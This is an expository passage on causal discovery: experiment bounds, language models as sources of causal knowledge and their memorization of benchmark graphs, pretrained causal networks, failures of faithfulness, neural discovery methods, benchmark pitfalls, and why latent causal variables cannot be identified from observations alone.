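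With eight variables, the worst case requires seven experiments. In that case all 28 pairs are adjacent in the graph, and any of 40,320 causal orders could be the true one. After six experiments, two variables remain untested. If they are consecutive in the true order, swapping them gives another graph that fits all the results. A seventh experiment, on either variable, shows which comes first.

Far fewer experiments can be enough if each one randomizes several variables at once, independently of one another. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary to Identify All Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2005), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, showed that log₂ N + 1 such experiments, rounded down, are enough. For eight variables, that is four experiments.

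To see why, we can label the variables with the binary numbers 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomizes one variable and leaves the other alone. If the two are adjacent, this experiment reveals the direction of the arrow. However, all three experiments randomize variable 111, which cuts every arrow into it, so they cannot reveal whether such an arrow exists. A fourth round of observation alone shows which pairs are adjacent. Three rounds are not enough in the worst case, because distinguishing eight variables in three rounds uses all eight labels, including 111.

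For 1,000 variables, the two bounds are 999 and 10 experiments, but each of the ten would have to randomize hundreds of variables at once, which is rarely practical. These are worst-case figures, and observational data may already determine the direction of most arrows. But many experiments are too expensive or unethical to run. The bounds also apply only to measured variables that the experimenter can target; interventions on latent variables need separate theorems.

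### Stopping before the graph is complete

Someone who wants to know the effect of one action may not need the whole graph. After the uninformative battery experiment, the investigator still has two candidate graphs, but both imply that charging the battery would not make the owner more punctual. If that was all she wanted to know, she doesn't need to find out which graph is correct.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It concerns a single observed case, such as one image. Each candidate is a fully specified causal model, together with values of the noise terms that would produce that case. The user decides which interventions count and sets a limit on their cost, which grows with the number of variables they change. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

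- It finds an intervention within the limit on which at least two remaining candidates disagree.
- It tries this intervention on the real system.
- It discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result.

The algorithm stops when no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the original list, it is still there, so every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention, even those nobody tried. Observational data cannot provide this guarantee. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if two candidates both fit the observations but disagree on some share of interventions, any method that uses only observational data will, in the worst case, be wrong on at least half that share, however large the sample.

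They tested the algorithm on neural networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. In the training images, the color of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when they edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which color-based labels would differ from shape-based ones. The algorithm needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what each network was responding to.

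The guarantee holds only if the list of candidates includes the true model. In some networks, information bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so the true model was missing and the algorithm could issue a worthless certificate without any sign of trouble. Running twenty more random interventions takes little effort, but it exposed only 69% of these certificates.

### Language models as a source of causal knowledge

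Common sense rules out one of the three graphs for the old car, X ← Z ← W, because being late for work does not drain a battery. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) tried to get this kind of knowledge from GPT-4 by giving it the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asking which causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time on a standard collection of pairs, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier algorithm. The comparison is a little odd because the earlier algorithms worked only from measurements and GPT-4 only from names.

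Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) objected in *Causal Parrots* that language models' training text is full of causal statements, which a model can learn to repeat without being able to work out a causal relation that nobody has written down. On this view, a model's answer about altitude and temperature repeats what people have found, and would be the same whatever the measurements showed.

Recalled facts can still be useful, just as a doctor can rely on other people's research to know that smoking causes lung cancer. But recall cannot reveal a new causal relation, or show that a familiar one doesn't hold in the data at hand. To test whether a model can infer causes, researchers need questions whose answers it can't have read.

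Corr2Cause, a benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, replaces real variables with letters. Each question lists the correlations and conditional independences among a few variables, followed by a proposed causal relation such as "A directly causes B". The relation is valid only if it holds in every graph in the Markov equivalence class. For example, "A directly causes B" is valid if A and C are independent but both correlate with B, because B must then be a collider. It isn't valid if A and C become independent given B. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the dataset has more than 200,000 questions.

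None of the 17 models in the original evaluation did well, according to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025). *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists an F1 score of 0.29 for GPT-4, against 0.20 for random guessing. Its figures imply that only about 15% of the proposed relations are valid, so a model that rejected all of them would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4. Two models trained on the benchmark apparently learned its wording rather than the logic behind it. Training raised one smaller model's F1 to 0.95, but it fell to 0.55 when researchers paraphrased the questions. A version of GPT-3 trained in the same way fell from 0.86 to 0.47 when they renamed the variables.

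Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave two of them a prompt that described the steps of PC. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.65. When the researchers split the task into four prompts (find the adjacencies, find the colliders, apply Meek's rules, judge the proposed relation) and used a small program to pass each result to the next prompt, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.80.

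This is good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat causal facts, since nobody has published facts about A, B and C. But the prompts included the method and the questions stated the independences, so the models had to apply known rules to perfect information, which an ordinary implementation of PC would do without error. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it tests instead whether models can conduct effective experiments on their own.

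### Checking for memorized graphs

When the variables have real names, a high score may mean only that the answer was in the model's training data. Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4 on networks that researchers have used as benchmarks for decades, giving it each network's name and a list of its variables and asking for the arrows. GPT-4 reproduced three small networks perfectly and scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger ones.

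They then collected four graphs that experts had published more recently, and compared three methods on them. The first was PC. The second used only a language model, which explored the graph outward from variable to variable without seeing any data. The third combined the two: PC could not delete an edge that the language model had proposed, even if the data showed an independence, and it used the language model's directions before working out its own. These are the F1 scores with a standard linear independence test:

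| Graph | Variables | PC | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The language model had scored 0.93 on Asia, an old benchmark of eight variables about lung disease, so much of its earlier success probably came from memorization. The combined method did best on all four graphs, although no method was useful on the largest. However, the graphs treated as correct are based on expert opinion. The five experts consulted for the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them supported. A language model trained on medical text has an advantage at predicting what medical experts think, and a method that lets it override the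 data will also reproduce the experts' mistakes.

Work from 2026 suggests that memorization is still a problem, but that it varies with the network and the size of the model. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, given only the name of the Asia network, listed its structure almost perfectly, but recalled little or nothing of four others. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) audited open-weight models and found that four of the five large ones recalled every variable in a seven-variable benchmark, while five of the seven small ones recalled three or fewer.

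Renaming the variables is a common but weak precaution. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), Claude recognized well-known networks under changed names. It identified the Alarm network by its total of 37 variables and its groups of variables related to ventricular or heart rate measurements. For the best-known networks, it also matched the new names to the old ones. New names can also reveal causal relationships, as "vaccine-induced coagulopathy" does. However, the networks whose names leaked more causal information did not benefit more from the language model's help.

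*DMCD* (2026), which describes a method that combines variable descriptions with statistics, reports some evidence against memorization. The language model could not complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers or identify the papers from their variables, and further tests gave no sign that it was recalling whole graphs. These results make verbatim recall less likely, but the model may still have learned many of the individual causal facts.

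Researchers disagree about what to do with this knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues want more methods that combine language models with data. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that language models should help to inspect data, explain assumptions and interpret results, but should never supply arrows, directions or prior probabilities, because users could no longer tell whether a causal claim came from the data or from an association in text. This rule seems sensible when the aim is to discover something new, but it throws away useful information when the aim is only to avoid absurd graphs, as with the old car.

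### Networks trained on simulated causal models

A different kind of pretrained network works directly on tables of numbers. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes how developers train one. They generate a random structural causal model and use it to simulate both a table of observational data and the result of an intervention. The network learns to predict that result from the table. After training on many such examples, it can estimate the effect of a treatment from a new table in seconds, without further training.

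These networks estimate effects and do not usually return a graph. The user specifies which column is the treatment and which is the outcome. CausalPFN estimates the average outcome under each treatment for people with given characteristics. Do-PFN estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under an intervention, and CausalFM estimates the distribution of the difference between treated and untreated outcomes.

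CausalPFN and the standard version of CausalFM rely on three assumptions:

- **Ignorability:** among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Averaging over the hypertension groups in the drug example relied on this assumption.
- **Positivity:** people of every kind have some chance of receiving each treatment.
- **No interference:** one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome, which rules out many vaccines.

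Ignorability is untestable in practice, and pretraining does not remove the need for it. Stith and colleagues cite a proof that CausalPFN's estimates converge to the truth as the table grows if and only if the simulated models make the answer identifiable. Do-PFN's developers deliberately included models in which the answer is not identifiable, so that the network would express more uncertainty when a hidden common cause might be present.

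Stith and colleagues compared the three networks on two partly simulated datasets based on a well-known study of job training. CausalPFN's estimates of the average effect were off by 17% and 24%. A conventional method that fits separate models to treated and untreated people was off by 28% and 4%, and took about 30 minutes, while CausalPFN took 18 seconds. Do-PFN and CausalFM were off by 88% to 95% because they shrank the effect almost to zero. The simulated outcomes depended only on recorded characteristics, which guaranteed ignorability, so the comparison gives little evidence about performance when ignorability fails.

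Other pretrained networks do attempt causal discovery. Arrow returns a single graph, while FoundCause gives a probability for each directed edge and for a hidden common cause behind each pair of variables. An earlier network, CSIvA, generalized poorly to causal structures unlike those in its training data. When several graphs fit a table equally well, a network's choice among them depends entirely on the simulated models it was trained on. A network trained on linear models with non-Gaussian noise could learn the asymmetry in the lorry example and direct the edge correctly. If it were trained only on linear Gaussian models with unrestricted variances, any preference for one direction would reflect how often each kind of model appeared in the simulations.

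## Why finite data reveal less than the theory allows

The guarantees for PC and GES assume unlimited data and faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. In a finite sample, a near-cancellation looks much like an exact one, and near-cancellations are common in all but the smallest and sparsest graphs.

### How a cancellation misleads PC

Suppose exercise (X) increases appetite (Y), appetite increases weight (Z), and exercise also lowers weight directly:

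Y = 0.8X + N₂

Z = −0.4X + 0.5Y + N₃

Exercise and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. An extra unit of exercise adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to weight through appetite and subtracts 0.4 directly. Exercise and weight are therefore uncorrelated, even though exercise directly affects weight.

PC gets this wrong even with unlimited data. It deletes the edge between exercise and weight because the two are unconditionally independent, and it keeps the other two edges. Since the separating set does not include appetite, PC makes appetite a collider (exercise → appetite ← weight), which reverses the true arrow from appetite to weight. If PC's graph were right, an appetite suppressant would have no effect on weight, but in the true model lowering appetite by one unit lowers weight by half a unit.

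If the direct effect is −0.35 instead of −0.4, the distribution is faithful, so with enough data PC will keep all three edges. But the correlation between exercise and weight is then only about 0.045. An investigator needs about 3,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the usual 5% level. With 500 people, the test misses the correlation about five times in six, and PC then returns the same wrong graph as before. If the direct effect were −0.39, she would need about 98,000 people for the same 80% chance.

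The problem is much smaller when the causal order is already known. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, point out that it is then enough to test whether each possible arrow has a strength of zero. For exercise and weight, this means testing the correlation among people with the same appetite. When the direct effect is −0.35, that correlation is about −0.26, and about 110 people are enough to detect it. PC needs the larger sample because it isn't given the order, so it must also get the right result from the test that doesn't hold appetite fixed.

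### Why near-cancellations are common

Arrow strengths drawn at random would almost never cancel exactly, because unfaithful distributions have measure zero. This is the usual defence of faithfulness, but it doesn't help the investigator, who has data on 500 people.

Under faithfulness, PC is pointwise consistent, which means that for any particular faithful distribution, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. But Robins and colleagues showed in 2003, in a result that Uhler and colleagues cite, that PC is not uniformly consistent. No sample size keeps the probability of error below, say, 5% for every faithful distribution at once, because however large the sample is, some faithful distribution is so close to an unfaithful one that an investigator can't use the sample to tell them apart. She doesn't know in advance whether her distribution is one of these, so she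 never knows whether her sample is large enough.

Zhang and Spirtes proposed a stronger assumption in a 2003 paper, now online as *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012). For linear Gaussian models, a distribution is λ-strong-faithful if

|corr(A, B given C)| > λ

for every pair of variables A and B and every set C that does not d-separate them. The exercise model with a direct effect of −0.35 meets this condition for values of λ up to about 0.045. Zhang and Spirtes proved that PC is uniformly consistent under strong faithfulness, and λ can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. They also suggest that an assumption of about this strength is close to necessary for anyone without substantial background knowledge.

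Uhler and colleagues took linear models with unit noise variances, drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1, and derived lower bounds on the share of models that violate strong faithfulness. The bounds depend on the shape of the graph and the number of variables, p. The last column gives the bounds for ten variables and λ = 0.01.

| Shape of the graph | Share of models that violate the condition is at least | Ten variables |
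|---|---|---|
| Tree, with all arrows leading away from one variable | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 9% |
| Single ring, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 37% |
| One cause that acts on one effect through p − 2 parallel intermediates | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | over 99.9% |

A value of 0.01 is lenient, since detecting a single correlation of that size takes about 78,000 samples. Even at that value, the bound is already 63% for a tree with 100 variables.

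The shares grow so quickly because strong faithfulness constrains many correlations at once. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, which makes 11,520 correlations. Every correlation that does not correspond to a d-separation must stay away from zero. In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so effects cannot cancel and a violation requires a weak arrow. Each additional path creates new ways for effects to cancel.

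PC doesn't run all of these tests. Uhler and colleagues also derived bounds that count only the correlations PC essentially needs. These bounds are lower for the ring, at about 25%, but the same for the tree and the parallel graph. Stronger arrows would also help, because if their strengths ranged from −r to r, the bounds would hold with λ/r in place of λ. A violation means only that at least one correlation is too small. PC will then probably make a mistake, but the rest of its graph may still be right.

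A bigger problem is that the strengths of arrows may not be random at all. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that in living things and engineered systems cancellation is often the purpose of the mechanism. Gene A may act on gene C both directly and through gene B, which compensates for changes in A so that C's activity stays constant. Similarly, the weather affects the temperature inside a house, but a thermostat that works well keeps that temperature nearly constant. In such systems even exact cancellation is no coincidence, so the argument from measure zero doesn't apply.

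### Large graphs seldom have small separating sets

Near-cancellation makes PC delete edges that belong in the graph. In large graphs PC also tends to keep edges that don't belong there, and this can happen even if every independence test gives the right answer.

PC deletes an edge only when it finds a set that separates the two variables. *On the Unlikelihood of D-Separation* (Feigenbaum, Arpit and colleagues, 2024) shows that such sets are extremely rare in large random graphs. To separate two non-adjacent variables A and B, a set must include every shared neighbour that is the middle of a chain or a fork between them and exclude every one that is a collider. In a graph of 100 variables where half of all pairs are adjacent, A and B share about 25 neighbours. By the paper's bound, a set chosen by tossing a coin for each variable in such a graph separates A and B with a probability of at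 most about two in a million.

The PC algorithm tries small separating sets first, then larger ones, which is sensible when separating sets are small. But in a large graph with many arrows, most pairs of variables have many shared neighbours that a separating set must include, so small sets can't separate them. Researchers usually limit the size of the sets because independence tests become unreliable when they condition on many variables. This limit makes PC keep many false edges, but removing it makes the running time grow exponentially.

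The result does not cover extremely sparse graphs, in which the share of adjacent pairs falls towards zero as the graph grows. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that such graphs are a vanishingly small fraction of all graphs. This is weak evidence about which graphs occur in nature, where most things may well have few direct causes. However, Feigenbaum and colleagues mention that some researchers in epidemiology and finance consider sparsity unrealistic in their fields.

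### Scoring every graph on five variables

Like GES, neural causal discovery looks for the graph with the best score, but it uses neural networks to learn the distribution of each variable given its supposed direct causes. To avoid checking graphs one by one, most methods represent the graph with continuous numbers and adjust them gradually along with the networks. This is fast, but a poor result may come from the search, the networks or the data.

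The preprint *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to rule out the first two explanations as far as possible. The researchers simulated 90 datasets from random causal graphs with five variables and about five arrows, using small random neural networks with additive Gaussian noise as the mechanisms. They then trained a separate network for each of the 80 combinations of a variable and a possible set of direct causes, and repeated the training three times to average out chance variation. These networks had the same design as the ones that generated the data, so they could represent the true mechanisms. Finally, the researchers scored all 29,281 possible graphs on five variables, so the search could not miss the best one.

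They counted a dataset as recovered if the best-scoring graph was in the true Markov equivalence class:

| Samples | Datasets recovered, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6 |
| 250 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 35 |

With 8,000 samples, almost a quarter of the edges were wrong on average, a poor result for such small graphs. In principle, the data contained even more information than the experiment required, because the direction of every arrow can generally be identified when the mechanisms are nonlinear and the noise is additive.

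The method failed because wrong graphs scored better than the true one. In ten randomly chosen models, an average of 45.5 graphs scored significantly better than the true graph at 800 samples, 7.1 at 2,500 and 1.3 at 8,000. A better search algorithm would not have helped, because it would only have found one of these wrong graphs sooner.

Near-violations of faithfulness seem to explain much of this. Olko and colleagues estimated λ for each dataset by finding the threshold on rank correlations that best distinguished d-separated pairs from the others. They used rank correlations because the mechanisms were nonlinear. Datasets whose graphs the method recovered from only 20 samples had a λ of about 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 were all below 0.05. Low values are also common. Among graphs with six variables and few arrows, only about half of the simulated distributions were strong-faithful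 at λ = 0.03, and about a fifth at 0.1.

### How four neural methods compare

Nobody can score every graph on 30 variables, so Olko and colleagues tested four practical methods separately. DCDI and SDCD each return one graph. DiBS and BayesDAG are Bayesian and return a distribution over graphs, which the researchers scored by its average. They gave all four methods the same data and the same kind of network, and tuned each one on a grid of settings. "Errors" in the table means the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to reach the true equivalence class, averaged over 30 graphs.

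| Method | Errors, 10 variables | F1, 10 variables | Errors, 30 variables | F1, 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 16.9 | 0.52 | 45.9 | 0.73 |
| BayesDAG | 18.3 | 0.56 | 51.7 | 0.59 |
| DiBS | 16.9 | 0.61 | 68.0 | 0.23 |
| SDCD | 20.9 | 0.54 | 62.8 | 0.55 |

No method does well with both ten and 30 variables. DiBS, for example, has the highest F1 with ten but by far the lowest with 30. According to the preprint, all the methods got more than half of the edges wrong, but that is hard to reconcile with DCDI's F1 of 0.73.

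In this comparison, SDCD made more errors than DCDI, an older method, at both sizes, which is a little surprising. *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* (Nazaret, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SDCD because earlier methods of this kind were numerically unstable and performed poorly beyond tens of variables. But 30 variables is a small graph for a method whose main claimed advantage is scale, and the comparison used only observational data.

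Across 90 distributions on ten-variable graphs, the four methods made fewer errors on average where λ was higher. The rank correlation of −0.46 is clear evidence of a connection but leaves most of the variation in errors unexplained. The methods themselves probably explain part of the rest. DCDI stopped improving at about 250 samples and DiBS at about 800, whereas the exhaustive method on five variables kept improving beyond that. Olko and colleagues point out that the practical methods, unlike the exhaustive one, make a single network handle many different sets of causes.

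### Is it time for a new paradigm?

Olko and colleagues conclude that better architectures and better optimization will not be enough, and that the field needs a "paradigm shift". According to the published abstract, which is somewhat more specific than the preprint's, the failures come from errors in estimating the likelihood, and the harm from unfaithfulness comes from using methods that maximize a penalized likelihood.

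The exhaustive experiment is strong evidence for this narrower claim, because it rules out most of the usual explanations for failure and discovery still fails on very small graphs. The case against causal discovery from observational data in general is weaker. All the datasets came from random graphs with randomly initialized networks as mechanisms, and Olko and colleagues concede that real distributions might be strong-faithful even for large graphs, though they think it very unlikely. More data might also help. Between 800 and 8,000 samples, the number of wrong graphs that ranked above the true one fell by a factor of 35.

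Some of the same researchers have since proposed a fairly modest change, which is to use networks pretrained on many simulated datasets to avoid the errors in estimating likelihood (Sypniewski, Olko and colleagues, 2025, *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks*). Better estimates should help when a dataset contains enough information but the score doesn't make full use of it. They can't help much with the data from the 500 people in the exercise example, which look almost the same as data from a model with an exact cancellation.

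A more radical option is to rely on experiments to find the edges as well as to direct them. In the usual order of work, the investigator first finds the adjacencies from independences and then uses interventions to orient what remains. If a cancellation has already removed an edge, the interventions come too late. Mazaheri and colleagues reverse the order. Their method works as follows on the exercise model, with the exact cancellation:

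- Fixing exercise at a new level changes appetite but not weight. Fixing appetite changes weight. Fixing weight changes neither of the others. The causal order must therefore be exercise, appetite, weight.
- Exercise comes before weight in this order, so there may be a direct arrow between them. To find out, the investigator fixes appetite and then changes exercise as well. Weight now changes, because appetite can no longer compensate, so the arrow exists.

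The method still needs faithfulness, but in a much milder form. B is a most immediate child of A if the arrow A → B is the only directed path from A to B. The method requires that intervening on A change its most immediate children. Only one directed path leads from A to each of them, so no other path can cancel the effect. Every variable with effects has at least one such child. In the example, appetite is the most immediate child of exercise. An earlier condition by Chevalley and colleagues required an intervention to change every downstream variable, and the exercise model violates it because intervening on exercise doesn't change weight.

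This approach moves the difficulty from statistics to experiments. The number of interventions grows only with the square of the number of variables, but some interventions must target several variables at once. If k separate routes lead from one variable to another that is not its direct effect, the investigator may have to control k + 1 variables together. In the ten-variable graph with eight parallel intermediates, where strong faithfulness almost always fails, that means controlling nine of the ten. If she can't control that many, the resulting graph may contain extra arrows between variables connected by many routes, and independence tests can help remove some of them. The theory also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that interventions are hard, as when a gene is knocked out completely. Partly suppressing a gene, a common technique in biology, is a soft intervention.

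The work on relaxing faithfulness partly supports the call for a new paradigm. In theory, it lets researchers who can run many experiments avoid the problem of cancellation. An economist or epidemiologist who has only observational data must still assume something like strong faithfulness, or make an assumption about noise that has its own problems.

### How simulated data flattered the methods

Many causal discovery methods have done well on benchmarks despite these difficulties. One reason is that developers usually simulate the data, and simulated data can contain unintended clues to the correct answer.

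In a chain of four variables where each one equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that variance tends to increase along the causal order in the additive-noise models researchers commonly simulate. They call the degree of agreement between the variance order and the causal order varsortability. On the usual benchmarks, it was high enough to explain the strong results of some methods based on continuous optimization, and a simple baseline that exploits variance did just as well.

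In real data, variance depends on the choice of units, as with the delivery firm's lorries, so it is a poor guide to causal order. When Reisach and colleagues standardized the simulated data so that all variables had equal variance, the same methods could find neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

Standardizing is a useful precaution, but it doesn't remove every clue to the causal direction. In the chain of four variables, the correlations between neighbours are about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. They rise along the chain because each variable has more variance than the one before, while the noise added at each step stays the same size. Rescaling doesn't affect correlations, so a method could still use this pattern to guess the direction. Reisach and colleagues warn of such leftover patterns in the covariances and doubt the value of any generic benchmark that draws its parameters independently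 at random.

Simulations can therefore be misleading, because independently drawn parameters make the causal order easier to guess than it would be in practice. They also rule out the offsetting effects built into regulated systems such as thermostats and cells.

### Tests on real data with known causes

It would be better to test methods on real systems whose causes researchers already know, but few exist. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Compatibility*, note that finding the true graph usually requires experiments, which are often infeasible. They call recent findings on how methods perform on real data "disconcerting".

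Gene perturbation experiments provide known causes for testing causal discovery methods. If knocking out gene A changes the activity of gene C, then A is a cause of C, and a graph learned from undisturbed cells should contain a directed path from A to C. This is a fair test of whether a method finds real effects, but it can't confirm individual arrows in the graph, because the knockout doesn't show whether A affects C directly or through other genes.

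A lack of response is even harder to interpret. In Mazaheri and colleagues' example, gene B compensates for changes in A, so knocking out A leaves C unchanged. A benchmark scored on the assumption that no response means no causal link would count the correct arrow A → C as a mistake, and would give credit to any method that missed the arrow because of the same cancellation. Knocking out A and B together would resolve the ambiguity. Mazaheri and colleagues had to evaluate their own method on synthetic data because they lacked real datasets with large-scale interventions.

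Physical test rigs avoid this problem because their builders know the causal graph. Olko and colleagues recommend a set of rigs called "causal chambers" (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2025). Researchers have also used one of them, a light tunnel, to test methods that must learn the variables themselves. A rig's noise and mechanisms are physical rather than simulated, so a method can't exploit patterns that researchers tend to build into simulations. However, a rig is a small, well-designed system, so a method that fails on one is unlikely to work on a cell, and a method that succeeds still might not.

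### Checking a method against itself

People who apply causal discovery to their own data usually have no true graph to compare the output with. Faller and colleagues propose running the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checking whether the results contradict each other.

In the exercise model, for example, suppose the investigator has also recorded the dose of a diuretic, which lowers weight and is unrelated to exercise and appetite. When she runs PC on exercise, appetite and weight, the cancellation makes it return a graph in which weight causes appetite. She then runs it on appetite, weight and the diuretic. Appetite and the diuretic are independent and both correlate with weight, so PC makes weight a collider and returns a graph in which appetite causes weight. This contradicts the first graph, so at least one of them is wrong.

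Ordinary cross-validation would not have revealed the problem. It splits the people into groups and checks whether the results agree, but exercise and weight are uncorrelated in the whole population, so PC would make the same mistake in every large group. Faller and colleagues propose that a causal method should give stable answers across subsets of variables, just as a statistical method should across subsets of data points.

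Faller and colleagues define two kinds of contradiction between causal graphs that an algorithm infers from different subsets of variables. Two graphs are graphically incompatible if no larger causal graph could produce both with some of its variables hidden. They are interventionally incompatible if they imply different effects for the same intervention and no single causal model could produce both. For example, one graph may imply that changing X alters Y while the other implies that it does not. Faller and colleagues prove that if the algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset, both kinds of contradiction disappear as the sample grows.

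A contradiction therefore means that an assumption is false or the sample is too small, but it doesn't show which. In the example, the first run violated faithfulness, and the second violated causal sufficiency because it left out exercise, a common cause of appetite and weight. The second run still got the direction right. An algorithm's graph for the full set of variables may also be correct even if its results on subsets conflict, though Faller and colleagues reasonably argue against trusting the algorithm in that case.

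Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that ranks the variables by a simple property such as entropy, draws an arrow from each variable to all later ones, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other, because they don't predict the effect of any intervention. Consistency is stronger evidence when an algorithm's graphs are specific enough that they could have contradicted each other. In Faller and colleagues' experiments, a score based on the number of contradictions correlated significantly with the number of wrong edges, so the test can help researchers choose between algorithms when they have no other way to tell which is more accurate.

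## Why causal variables cannot be learned from observations alone

Causal discovery algorithms such as PC and GES need a table of causal variables, which raw pixels or text do not provide. In causal representation learning, the latent variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) follow a structural causal model, and the learner sees only observations x = g(z), where g is an unknown mixing function. Researchers usually assume that g is invertible, so each observation corresponds to exactly one setting of the latent variables. Without further assumptions, z cannot be recovered even from unlimited samples, which can be proved by rotating the latent variables.

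### Rotating the latent variables

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a room in which only two things vary, the brightness of a lamp (z₁) and the height of a balloon (z₂). The two are independent, neither affects the other, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. A rotation R changes neither distances nor areas, so Rz has the same density as z. The same argument works for any number of variables.

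A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

w₁ and w₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ · (1 − 1) = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. An investigator who believes that w₁ and w₂ are the true variables only needs to change the mixing function to one that rotates w back and then applies g. Her model then produces the same photographs with the same frequencies.

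Changing one variable has different effects in the two models. Raising z₁ by one unit brightens the lamp and does not move the balloon. Raising w₁ by one unit, with w₂ fixed, brightens the lamp and lifts the balloon by about 0.71 units each, so adjusting the brightness with w₁ alone would also move the balloon.

The causal graph is just as uncertain. A model with variables v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₁ + z₂ also fits the photographs perfectly. Its second variable equals the first plus independent noise, so its graph has an arrow from v₁ to v₂, although the lamp has no effect on the balloon.

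Statisticians encountered this problem long ago in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it informally. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully described by its variances and covariances. Ten measurements have 55 of these, which is too few to determine the 100 unknown coefficients of a linear function from ten factors to ten measurements.

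### Why nonlinear mixing makes the problem worse

In the delivery example, non-Gaussian noise revealed the arrow's direction. It also helps here, provided the mixing is linear. Suppose brightness and height are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so the possible pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When w₁ takes its largest value, at a corner of the diamond, w₂ must be 0. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, and the learner can reject them.

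Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the combinations of measurements that are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. If the latent variables are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear, ICA recovers them up to their order and scale.

Cameras do not mix linearly, because the balloon covers some pixels and uncovers others as it rises. If g can be any smooth invertible function, the learner can no longer reject the rotation. We can convert brightness and height to percentiles, replace each percentile with the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian, rotate, and reverse the conversion. The new variables are independent and uniform, like the originals, but each depends on both brightness and height.

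*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that two or more independent latent variables with a density cannot be identified from observations alone. Infinitely many invertible transformations preserve the variables' joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method that recovers one set of variables perfectly therefore fails to recover the others, and the observations provide no basis for choosing among them.

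An older construction, which Georges Darmois published in 1952, makes the difficulty look even worse. People's heights and weights are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height can therefore be treated as one of two independent sources of the data. So can weight, if we convert height to a percentile instead. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalized the construction in 1999. If independence is the only criterion, any observed variable, even a single pixel, could count as a latent one, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

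Restricting the mixing function g can help. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that with two variables, the solution is unique up to a rotation if g preserves angles and a few other conditions hold. This restriction is severe, and no one would expect a camera to satisfy it.

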